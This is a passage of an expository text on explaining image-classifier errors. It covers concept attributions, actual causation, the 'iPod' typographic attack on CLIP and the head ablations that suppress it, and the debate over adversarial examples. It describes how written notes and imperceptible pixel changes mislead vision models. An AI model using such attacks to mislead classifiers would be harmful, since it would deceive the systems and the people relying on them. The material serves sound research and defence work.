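| Logit | 5.2 | 4.9 | +0.3 |

The ball contributes more than anything else to the *volleyball* logit, but it contributes almost as much to *basketball*. Without the ball, the logits would be 3.6 for *volleyball* and 3.4 for *basketball*, so the network would still answer *volleyball*. Without the limbs, they would be 4.1 and 4.2, and the network would answer correctly. The ball is therefore a good explanation of why the network chose *volleyball* over *teapot*, but it explains little about why it chose *volleyball* over *basketball*. Perhaps the players had raised their arms in a way that is more common in volleyball photographs.

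These subtractions assume that deleting one concept leaves the other contributions unchanged, which isn't generally true even in a B-cos network. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and receives two concepts with activations of 3 and 4. The inputs match the pattern of the weights perfectly, so the factor is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Deleting the second concept leaves a weighted sum of 1.8 but worsens the match, which lowers the factor to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. Subtraction would have predicted 1.8, even though the two contributions added up exactly to the original output.

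Testing the ranking therefore requires deleting concepts and observing the effect. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this for eight photographs from each of 50 ImageNet classes, deleting the concepts that contributed most first and recording how quickly the top logit fell. It fell faster than when they followed the order given by either of two older measures of importance. This supports the ranking in general, but it doesn't show which deletion would have corrected the basketball photograph's classification.

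Oddly, deleting just a few concepts from an early layer in this test made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active in every photograph, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent an average of the activations. When the researchers left these concepts in place, the method still did better than the older measures. Such a concept can contribute heavily to a logit, but because it is present in every photograph, it is unlikely to explain why the network got this one wrong and others right.

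### Heat maps

A more familiar explanation is a heat map, which colours a photograph according to how much each part contributed to the answer. It shows where the evidence was but not what the network detected there. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues made heat maps for both logits of the basketball photograph and found that these alone didn't make clear why the network confused the two sports. A map that highlights the players and the ball would fit either label.

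An early experiment tested whether such pictures help people understand errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed 150 online workers photographs with their correct labels and asked them to pick the wrong label that a classifier had given. Also showing the workers machine-generated visual interpretations lowered their average accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. The test is demanding because workers had to work out what the network had confused the object with. The experiment tested methods from 2020, and newer ones might do better.

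A list of concepts wouldn't necessarily help people to guess. In the user study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable each concept looked, but didn't guess any labels. Heat maps did help with these ratings. Each concept came with ten photographs that activated it strongly, and marking the relevant part of each photograph raised the ratings of concepts from an early layer by about half a point out of five. Volunteers could recognise an upward curve, for instance, once they saw which part of the picture to look at.

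A heat map of where a feature is active can also draw attention to the wrong part of an image. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, studied a transformer that processes images in patches and mixes information between them. One feature, which they call "despair", was most active at an irrelevant patch of background. They traced the activation back to the pixels that produced it, which showed spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

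### A cat classified as a boxer dog

Kim and colleagues traced how concepts in one layer of a classifier contribute to concepts in the next. They grouped similar activations in each layer into clusters, treated the centre of each cluster as a concept, and estimated how strongly each concept affected those in later layers. The result is a graph with concepts as points and influences as arrows.

They used it to examine a photograph of a tiger cat that the network classified as a boxer dog. The graph contains two main routes. One starts in the lower half of the photograph and leads through concepts such as striped legs to *tiger cat*. The other starts in the upper half and leads through boxer-like features to *boxer*. The second route had more influence on the classification.

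This links each side of the confusion to a region and to intermediate steps, which a list of contributions does not do. To check the graph's arrows, Kim and colleagues took 100 ImageNet photographs and deleted the concepts ranked as most influential on a later concept. The later concept weakened faster than when they used other estimates of influence to choose what to delete. But they offer the cat only as a qualitative example. A direct test would be to switch off the boxer route, as researchers do when they test circuits by ablation, and see whether the network then answers *tiger cat*.

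It would also help to know what the upper half of the photograph shows. If it shows a real boxer, the photograph has two correct labels, and the second route worked as it should.

### Enough to keep the answer, enough to change it

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), precisely defines two kinds of explanation in terms of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the network's answer no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the answer. A set is minimal if every concept in it is needed, so one photograph can have several explanations of each kind.

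If we treat the made-up contributions as fixed, the *volleyball* error has two contrastive explanations, the limbs and the volleyball-only concept, because erasing either one changes the classification to *basketball*. Its one abductive explanation is both together, because they keep *volleyball* ahead by 2.6 to 2.5 even in the worst case, where the ball and jerseys are erased and everything that favours *basketball* remains.

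A vocabulary of hundreds of concepts has too many combinations to test them all. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never switches the network from its original answer to another, so they need only one test per set. For an abductive explanation, they keep the concepts in the set, erase all the others and check that the answer stays the same.

They report evidence for this assumption, but the assumption could easily fail for errors, because a misclassified photograph often contains evidence for the correct label. In the table, the ball alone passes the short test, with scores of 1.6 for *volleyball* and 1.5 for *basketball*. Restoring the basketball-only concept then changes the answer to *basketball*, by 2.6 to 1.6. Under the short test, the ball would therefore count as a sufficient reason for the error, even though it hardly contributed to it.

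Canizales and colleagues applied their method to several classifiers of ordinary photographs and satellite images. They used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to translate words into directions in each classifier's activations. The number of explanations depended heavily on how they searched and how they erased concepts. For trucks that one network misclassified, the average ranged from 7 to 421 contrastive explanations per photograph. Most explanations applied to few photographs, but in most of the groups of errors and correct answers they examined, ten or fewer were enough to cover every photograph. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more photographs than longer ones.

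Some of the most widely shared explanations make little sense, such as smoke, a rat and a duck for satellite images of lakes that CLIP itself classified as forest. The network may have used a visual pattern that the vocabulary had no better words for, or the translation into words may have gone wrong. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the translation is responsible for differences between networks. One of their three erasure methods first rewrites the activations as a mixture of concepts. For one type of network, this step often changed the answer before anything had been erased, so they dropped the method for that type.

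### When either of two features would have been enough

A contrastive explanation can contain several concepts because sometimes erasing any one of them doesn't change the answer. Suppose another basketball photograph shows a net in the background and players in knee pads. Each of these adds 1 to the lead of *volleyball* over *basketball*, and everything else in the photograph subtracts 0.6, so *volleyball* leads by 1.4. Erasing either concept leaves it ahead by 0.4, while erasing both changes the answer to *basketball*. Testing one concept at a time therefore misses both, and the same can happen when neurons are tested one at a time.

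Lawyers have a similar problem with the "but-for" test. Under this test, something caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, considers a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes a tree. If either alone was enough to start the fire, neither passes the test, because the other would still have started it.

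Halpern's solution is a definition of actual causation, meaning the causation of one particular event. A set of facts caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome would not have happened if those facts had been different and some set of other facts, possibly empty, had stayed as they actually were.
3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.

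In the forest, the match and the lightning together are the cause, and each is part of it. The same is true of the net and the knee pads. Earlier versions of the definition counted each one as a cause by itself, because they allowed us to suppose that the other was absent.

The second condition matters when one part of a system can take over from another. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although she clearly broke the bottle. Halpern holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown, so her throw is a cause and Billy's isn't.

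Something similar could happen in a classifier. Suppose the net suppresses the knee-pad concept, which becomes active only if one erases the net. Erasing the net would again leave the answer at *volleyball*, but this time because the knee-pad concept becomes active.

| What happens in the network | Answer without the net | Actual cause | Responsibility of net | Responsibility of knee pads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
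| Both concepts are active | *volleyball* | Both together | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The net suppresses the knee pads | *volleyball* | The net | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two columns show the degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern define in *Responsibility and Blame* as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the thing in question. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, since any of them could have changed the result. When the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would first have to switch sides, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. The measure doesn't depend on intentions or moral fault, so it also makes sense for parts of a network.

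It also seems to fit how people judge causes. Miller reports an experiment in which it predicted people's judgements about members of a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. He adds that people are likely to consider a more responsible cause a better explanation.

The restriction to what actually happened matters for a classifier with many labels. Halpern describes an election that A wins against B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate, C, is added and gets no votes, the earlier definitions, unlike Halpern's modified one, count B's two supporters as causes of A's victory. They allow us to suppose that eight of A's supporters voted for C, which leaves A ahead of C by 9 to 8. If one of B's supporters then switched to C, A would no longer win. Under the earlier definitions, evidence for *basketball* might likewise count as a cause of the answer *volleyball* merely because *rugby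 ball* is also a label.

What counts as a cause still depends on which facts one includes. Halpern shows that if we add facts about how the fire started (by match alone, by lightning alone, or by both), the lightning counts as a cause on its own. He considers this reasonable, because someone who adds those facts presumably cares about how the fire started. Similarly, an investigator who describes a network in terms of concepts may get a different answer from one who lists individual neurons. The choice also affects degrees of responsibility. If the knee pads correspond to ten neurons that each have to be switched off, the net's responsibility falls from 1/2 to 1/11, although the network is the same.

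### A robot that detects a person and doesn't brake

Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, uses these definitions to argue that finding a concept inside a network does not establish that it caused a failure. Ko's example is a toy robot controlled by a few equations, not a classifier or a trained network. It moves at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away, and coming within 0.3 metres counts as a failure. Three components set its acceleration:

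acceleration = −2 × hazard × (1 − suppressor) + drive

The *hazard* signal is 1 whenever a person is in view, and it should make the robot brake. The *suppressor* can block this braking while the robot has a task to do. In the example it is always 1, so the braking term is zero. The *drive* speeds the robot up whenever it falls below 1 metre per second, by 4 times the shortfall. The robot therefore keeps its speed and fails after 1.7 seconds.

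A researcher who looked for a representation of the person would find it in *hazard*, which is active throughout. But this doesn't explain the failure and, if anything, makes it more puzzling. Setting *hazard* to 0 changes nothing because the suppressor already blocks its effect.

The suppressor is the more likely cause, but the obvious tests seem to rule it out. Setting it to 0 for the first tenth of a second makes the robot brake hard, but the drive then restores its speed, so this delays the failure by only a tenth of a second. Setting it to 0 throughout slows the robot to 0.5 metres per second, the speed at which the drive exactly cancels the braking, and the robot still reaches the person after 3.3 seconds.

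The drive is a backup, like Billy's rock. It was idle in the original run, so Halpern's definition lets us hold it at zero. With the drive at zero and the suppressor off, the robot slows to a stop in about a quarter of a metre. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause, with a responsibility of 1/2.

So an explanation can correctly identify a cause even if removing that cause wouldn't prevent the failure. A repair would have to deal with both the suppressor and the drive. Ko also points out that this reasoning is weakened by its reliance on a slow robot whose drive stays idle, which the real controller would never produce. The further an imagined case is from what could happen, the less it supports a verdict.

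Ko built the fault into the robot, so the right answer was known in advance. Ko reports no experiments on real networks, and the robot differs from a classifier. Its backup depends on feedback from the outside world because it reacts to a change in speed, whereas a classifier processes a photograph in a single pass. But backups can exist within a single pass too. Ko cites the "Hydra effect" in language models, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one off. If something like this happened with the basketball photograph, erasing the volleyball-only concept might leave the answer unchanged even if that concept had caused the error.

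One practical response, from Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Intervening in Black Box*, is to remove several suspect concepts at once. They first find classes that a network often confuses, then train a simple model to imitate the network's answers for those classes using concepts expressed in words, such as "oval petals" for flowers. They identify the concepts that most lower the correct class's score or raise a wrong class's score, and set the weights of those concepts to zero. Finally, they retrain the original network to match the corrected simple model.

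This raised accuracy by at most 2.64 per cent across five image datasets. To show that the gain came from removing the causes of the errors, one would have to compare it with the gain from removing the same number of concepts at random.

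## An apple classified as an iPod

Researchers have compared chosen parts with random ones for a different error, which became well known in 2021. The image classifier CLIP labels a green apple correctly, but labels it *iPod* if someone sticks a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called this a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The attack needs only pen and paper, and people can see what causes the error, unlike in attacks that make image changes too small to see.

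Researchers have since explained such errors in terms of the network's features, circuits, training data and task. They mostly studied different versions of CLIP, so the explanations don't all concern the same network or the same picture of an apple.

### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both networks on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training made the list for each image similar to the list for its own caption and unlike the lists for other captions. One can think of the lists as points in a single space, where images lie close to captions that fit them.

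CLIP has no fixed set of labels. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of an apple". The similarity between the photograph and each caption serves as that label's logit, and the label with the highest logit is the answer.

Suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for apples and one for iPods, and the picture of the apple with the note gets 2 and 3. The caption "an apple" has the numbers 1 and 0, and "an iPod" has 0 and 1. Multiplying the picture's numbers by the matching numbers for each caption and adding the results gives logits of 2 for *apple* and 3 for *iPod*, so CLIP classifies the picture as an *iPod*. To explain the error, we have to show why a handwritten word raises the second number as if there were an iPod in the picture.

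The effect can be very strong. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. CLIP gave *iPod* a probability of 95.5 per cent and *meerkat* 0.2 per cent.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh and colleagues found the beginnings of an explanation in CLIP's individual neurons. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar neuron in a human brain, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal.

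If CLIP represents iPods in the same way, the word and the object raise some of the same activations, and the rest of the network has trouble telling them apart. Writing should then also be able to mislead CLIP without spelling out a label. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron.

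This doesn't require a neuron specifically for iPods. CLIP represents most of the famous people it recognises by combinations of neurons. Some features are harder to find. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph comes from San Francisco, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no obvious combination, such as "California" and "city". They suspect the information is represented by a direction across many neurons or by something more complicated.

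### The heads that carry the text

The multimodal neurons don't show how the word gets from the note to the final list of numbers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for that route in five networks from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

The image side of each is a transformer, which keeps a list of activations for each patch of the photograph and another list, called the class token, that collects information about the whole picture. CLIP compares the final version of the class token with the captions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head divides its attention between the patches and the class token, then adds the information it collects to the class token.

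Hufe and colleagues took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and printed the name of a wrong class somewhere on each. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict either the object or the printed word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. The probes could hardly detect the word in the early layers, but their accuracy on it rose steeply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99 per cent by the end.

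A probe shows what information is present but not which part of the network supplied it. Hufe and colleagues therefore scored each attention head by the share of its attention to patches that falls on patches with text. For example, a head that puts 0.4 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on patches with text and 0.3 on other patches scores 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. In the smallest network, a few heads scored far higher than the rest. All were in the second half of the network, and the probes for the word improved sharply only after these heads.

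The researchers then went down this ranking and switched off one head at a time, setting its contribution to the class token to zero and leaving the patches alone. A head stayed off if this raised accuracy on the photographs with words. The search ended when switching off the next head would have brought the total loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help.

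| Network | Heads switched off | Accuracy without added words | With added words | With added words, heads off | With added words blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

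The ablation raised accuracy on the photographs with words by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on the ordinary ones by less than one point. It also worked on handwriting, although the researchers had chosen the heads using printed words. On three collections of photographs with misleading sticky notes, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, added words reduced accuracy on one set of images from 84.1 to 62.1 per cent, and switching off heads chosen for that network raised it to 81.4 per cent.

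Hufe and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken the effect. In the chosen heads, they fixed the share of attention that stays on the class token and divided the rest among the patches in the original proportions. For the head in the example, raising that share from 0.4 to 0.8 would cut its attention to text from 0.3 to 0.1. The higher they set the class token's share, the less probable the printed label became.

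### Connections instead of heads

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (April 2026) described a more detailed search, for the connections between a network's parts. They ran a version of CLIP on photographs with a word added and on the same photographs without it. Then, for one connection at a time, they took the run with the word and swapped in the signal from the run without it. If this hardly changed the logit for the word's label, they left the connection out of the circuit. To correct errors, they subtracted the average difference that the word makes to the signals in the remaining connections, rather than cutting those connections.

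One of the 13 words tested was "ipod". When it was written many times in small letters, CLIP answered *iPod* for 39.7 per cent of the photographs, and the correction reduced this to 2.4 per cent. Accuracy rose from 35.0 to 50.8 per cent, compared with 56.6 per cent on photographs without text. The correction therefore removed nearly all the *iPod* answers but recovered only about three-quarters of the lost accuracy, so preventing the answer *iPod* doesn't always restore the right label.

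Correcting the same number of connections outside the circuit didn't reduce the attacks' success until it had badly damaged the network's general accuracy. This is good evidence that the search found connections that matter specifically for text.

The correction worked even when Żukowska and colleagues limited it to connections into the early layers, although the probes in *Dyslexify* found little trace of the word before the second half of the network. Those probes examined only the class token, and information about the word may already be in the patches before the heads copy it.

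There may also be more than one circuit. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated their search for the circuits that recognise ordinary classes, such as breeds of dog, they found a somewhat different set of connections each time. Two circuits for the same class typically shared 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections. The researchers think several overlapping sets can recognise the same class.

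### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled photographs to test each head. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that does not need them. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, Liu and colleagues trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder to break the head's output into patterns. Some patterns respond to photographs that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, while others respond to photographs that have only lettering in common. They picked out the heads whose patterns respond to unusually dissimilar photographs, then moved all of those heads' attention from the patches to the class token.

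The biggest gain was 46.9 points, from about 39 to 86 per cent, for one network on a collection of fewer than 200 photographs with sticky notes. Averages over five networks give a more balanced comparison. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are three collections of photographs with misleading words.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
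| Dyslexify, as rerun by Liu and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Dyslexify, as originally published | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Label-free method | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |

The label-free method is clearly better on one collection, slightly better on another and no better on the third. It also loses more accuracy on ordinary photographs, including 3.3 points in the largest network. A variant that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the gains.

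Liu and colleagues criticise Dyslexify for ranking heads by where they attend. A head may attend to a patch with text but pass on something else about it, perhaps the colour of the paper, so the ranking may reflect correlation and not cause. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but Dyslexify also tests each head by switching it off before adding it to the circuit. The criticism therefore applies mainly to heads that Dyslexify may have missed, since its search can end before it reaches them. The label-free ranking is also imperfect, as its correlation with the measured effect of suppressing each head alone was 0.71 in one network and 0.40 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

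For comparison, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of heads in each network, each the same size as the chosen set. The average effect on photographs with words ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, depending on the network, but suppressing the best random set in each network produced a gain of about 12 to 17 points. Suppressing the chosen heads produced a larger gain than that in every network, though by only 0.2 points in the largest network. A gain of ten points alone would therefore be weak evidence that someone had found the right heads.

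Liu and colleagues also tried the method on three families of models that answer questions about images. Accuracy rose modestly in two families but didn't improve significantly in the third, InternVL. When they repeated the search on an InternVL model, it selected rather different heads, which suggests that this model may have no localised circuit for text.

### Explaining the error or only carrying the text

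The ablations show that the word affects the answer through certain heads, but not why the word outweighs the apple once it reaches the class token.

Hufe and colleagues used a text-recognition program to find and blur the added words, which prevented more errors than Dyslexify did in all five networks. Blurring shows that the words caused those errors, but not how CLIP works. Switching off heads, as Dyslexify does, is more informative because it locates a step through which information about the word has to pass. But a successful repair can't by itself show that the error arises at that step.

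The heads seem to be working normally. Ablating them made the networks 8 to 30 points worse at matching pictures of words with the right word from a list. The same heads help with a shop sign and do harm with the note on the apple, so "error heads" would be a misleading name, just as "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would be for transistors that a microprocessor needs to run the game. Liu and colleagues also ranked heads by their response to scrambled letters and got nearly the same order as with real words, so what distinguishes these heads is their response to lettering in general, rather than to iPods or apples.

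The heads and the multimodal neurons together suggest a mechanism for the whole error. In this mechanism, the heads copy the word to the class token, where it activates features that a real iPod would also activate, and these features bring the image closer to the caption "an iPod". But Goh and colleagues mainly studied neurons in a version of CLIP that isn't a transformer. Researchers would still have to trace all the steps in one network and test whether suppressing the shared features restores the label *apple* while the heads are left on.

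### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

The heads and neurons don't explain why training produced a network that relies so much on text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the reason in LAION-2B, the collection of about 2 billion captioned images used to train many OpenCLIP networks. A text-recognition program found writing in 54.6 per cent of the images, including book covers, posters, advertisements and slides. For about 61 per cent of the images with writing, the caption repeats at least one of the words exactly. In the whole collection, about 15 per cent of caption words also appear in the image, or 30 per cent allowing for misread letters.

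Training rewards CLIP for matching images with their captions. If a picture and its caption both contain the word "iPod", the network can match them without recognising anything else in the picture. This shortcut fails when the word is on an apple.

Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by training new networks on different selections from LAION-2B. They found that captions repeating the writing in the images reduced accuracy far more than the writing itself did. One type of network classified 20.4 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly after training on 3 million images chosen at random. The figure was 19.3 per cent when all 3 million images contained writing but their captions repeated none of it, and 1.2 per cent when the images contained every word of their captions.

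They also trained a network on 107 million images, filtered to exclude any with detectable text. To measure how strongly it responds to writing, they showed it pictures of single words on a blank background and calculated how similar its list for each picture was to its list for the same word as a caption. The average similarity was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.37 for OpenCLIP. This supports the explanation, but the pictures contained only words, so they did not test whether writing would change how the network classifies an object such as an apple. The new network was also less accurate on ImageNet, at 52.6 per cent against 63.3 and 66.6. Much of that gap may be due to its much smaller training set.

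The shortcut probably spread from one network to the next. LAION-2B's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to score how similar each image was to its caption, and kept the images that scored high enough. Lin and colleagues found that painting over the text in a sample of these images lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.297, while painting over areas shaped like the text in other images lowered it only to 0.326. The filter was therefore more likely to keep images whose captions repeat their text. In an older collection that wasn't filtered with CLIP, only 6 per cent of caption words appear in the images.

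This explanation applies most directly to networks trained on LAION-2B. OpenAI's CLIP, which misclassified the original apple, had different training data. It's a reasonable guess that those captions also repeated the text in the pictures, since they came from the internet too. The explanation concerns a pattern across hundreds of millions of captions and doesn't identify particular training images behind the error.

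### A caption that was not on the list

CLIP had to choose from a list of short captions that didn't include "an apple with a note saying iPod". Suppose we add that caption to the toy example with the numbers 0.7 and 0.7, and that switching off the text heads lowers the photograph's second number from 3 to 0.5.

| Caption | Logit with all heads on | Logit with text heads off |
|---|---|---|
| "an apple" | 2 | 2 |
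| "an iPod" | 3 | 0.5 |
| "an apple with a note saying iPod" | 3.5 | 1.75 |

With all heads on, the long caption scores highest, although nothing in the network has changed. In 2021, people found that more descriptive captions considerably reduced such errors in the real CLIP. So it is misleading to say that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. Its list of numbers may well represent both the apple and the note, and the short captions force a choice between them.

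With its text heads turned off, the toy network picks *apple*, but it can no longer pick the long caption, the most accurate of the three. Whether that counts as a repair depends on what people want from the network. Someone sorting fruit can ignore the note, but someone searching for photographs of labelled products needs the network to read the text. Lin and colleagues found the same conflict when they trained BLIP, another kind of network. Training it on images with text rather than images without text raised its accuracy on questions about writing in pictures from 13.7 to 19.1 per cent, but lowered it on general questions from 71.2 to 68.9 per cent.

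Better captions are only a partial remedy, because an engineer can't write one for every note that somebody might stick on an apple, and many applications need a one-word answer. The missing caption also doesn't explain why the network scored *iPod* higher than *apple*.

### Which question each level answers

The four explanations are compatible because they answer different contrastive questions about the same mistake. They also make different predictions, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than others.

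| Level | Question it answers | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Why did the note lead to *iPod* rather than another wrong label? | Related words and symbols also mislead CLIP | A few striking examples |
| Circuits | Why did the note affect the answer rather than make no difference? | Suppressing a few heads prevents errors from print and handwriting, and impairs word recognition | Tests on many networks, some with random controls |
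| Training data | Why does this network make the mistake, when one trained on other captions might not? | Captions that don't repeat text produce a network less sensitive to writing | Retraining, tested on words without objects |
| Task | Why *iPod* rather than "an apple with a note saying iPod"? | Adding such a caption makes the error rarer | Informal trials |

The circuits are most useful to an engineer who has to protect an existing classifier, though they may just blur the text instead. The finding about captions is more useful to someone about to train a new classifier, because it suggests a way to prevent the problem.

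Some of the variation between words remains unexplained at every level. When Żukowska and colleagues wrote a single large word on each photograph, "orange" changed the answer to *orange* 56.5 per cent of the time, while "wing" changed it to *wing* only 1.7 per cent of the time. CLIP's general tendency to respond to text doesn't explain this difference. Perhaps "orange" appears more often in both pictures and captions, or perhaps CLIP has a clearer feature for oranges than for wings. One could check the first by counting the words in LAION-2B, and the second by comparing how CLIP represents each word and the thing it names.

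## Images misclassified after changes too small to see

An image classifier can misclassify a picture after a change to its pixels that is too small for people to see. In a well-known case, a network that had correctly classified a photograph of a panda classified it as a gibbon after such a change. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. An algorithm finds the change by searching for one the network is sensitive to, and the change usually looks like random noise when magnified. People would still label the picture *panda*, so the new answer counts as an error.

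One explanation for these errors is that the photographs contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, and the change reverses them. A competing explanation is that the network stores more features than it can keep separate, and the change works through the overlaps between them.

### Predictive but fragile features

The first explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label multiplied by the feature is above zero on average. It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging permitted change to each image. The paper calls a useful feature non-robust if it fails this second test.

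For example, suppose furriness and a faint texture both have an average of 0.6. If the permitted changes can lower furriness by at most 0.1, its average stays at 0.5 or more. If they can lower the texture by 1, its average can fall to −0.4, and the texture then points to the wrong label. Nothing in ordinary training favors furriness, because the two features predict the label equally well in unaltered photographs.

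To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered training photographs imperceptibly so that a network misclassified them, then replaced each correct label with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labeled *dog*. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all the cats, for instance, got the same wrong label.

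| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The most surprising result is the 43.7 per cent in the last row. Under the fixed rule, what a person can see in each training picture points to the wrong label, so a network that learned only from visible content would get almost every test photograph wrong. The network could score this well only if the invisible changes contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the labelled class.

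Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that retained mainly the features used by a robust network. They had produced that network by adversarial training, which includes correctly labelled adversarial examples in the training data. A new network trained in the ordinary way on this set was much harder to fool than usual, so the data affect how vulnerable a network is even if the training procedure stays the same. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, accuracy under a fairly strong attack was only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent after adversarial training. They found that the images in the new training set still contained non-robust features.

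If this explanation is right, a list of named concepts, like the one for the basketball photograph, leaves out patterns that the network uses but people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

### Features or bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, one of which concerned the version with random labels. An alteration that pushes a picture towards *dog* may add a very faint trace of something visible, such as a dog's ears, and a network could learn from that. Goh (2019) calculated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. The original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they had designed the fixed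 rule to exclude this possibility. A faint trace of a dog can't outweigh a clearly visible cat, so the visible features still favour the wrong answers under the fixed rule.

Another reply, by Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was only learning what the first had learned from correct labels. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but pointed out that the first network could only pass on features that are good for classifying, which is what they had set out to show.

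The most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), showed that some adversarial examples have a different cause. Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that fooled one network but worked on another trained on the same task only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for ordinary ones. The changes to these images contained almost nothing that a network could learn from. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the resulting network classified only 2.5 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 23.7 per cent after training on ordinary adversarial examples.

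Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. If black is −1 and white is 1, a good classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was robust after a single pass through the training data. But once it had trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer for almost every test picture. The difference between black and white is about as robust as a feature can be, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

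Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that correcting faults such as overfitting would not get rid of all adversarial examples, not that all of them come from useful features. This claim is weaker than the original paper's title suggests, but the relabelling experiment supports it well.

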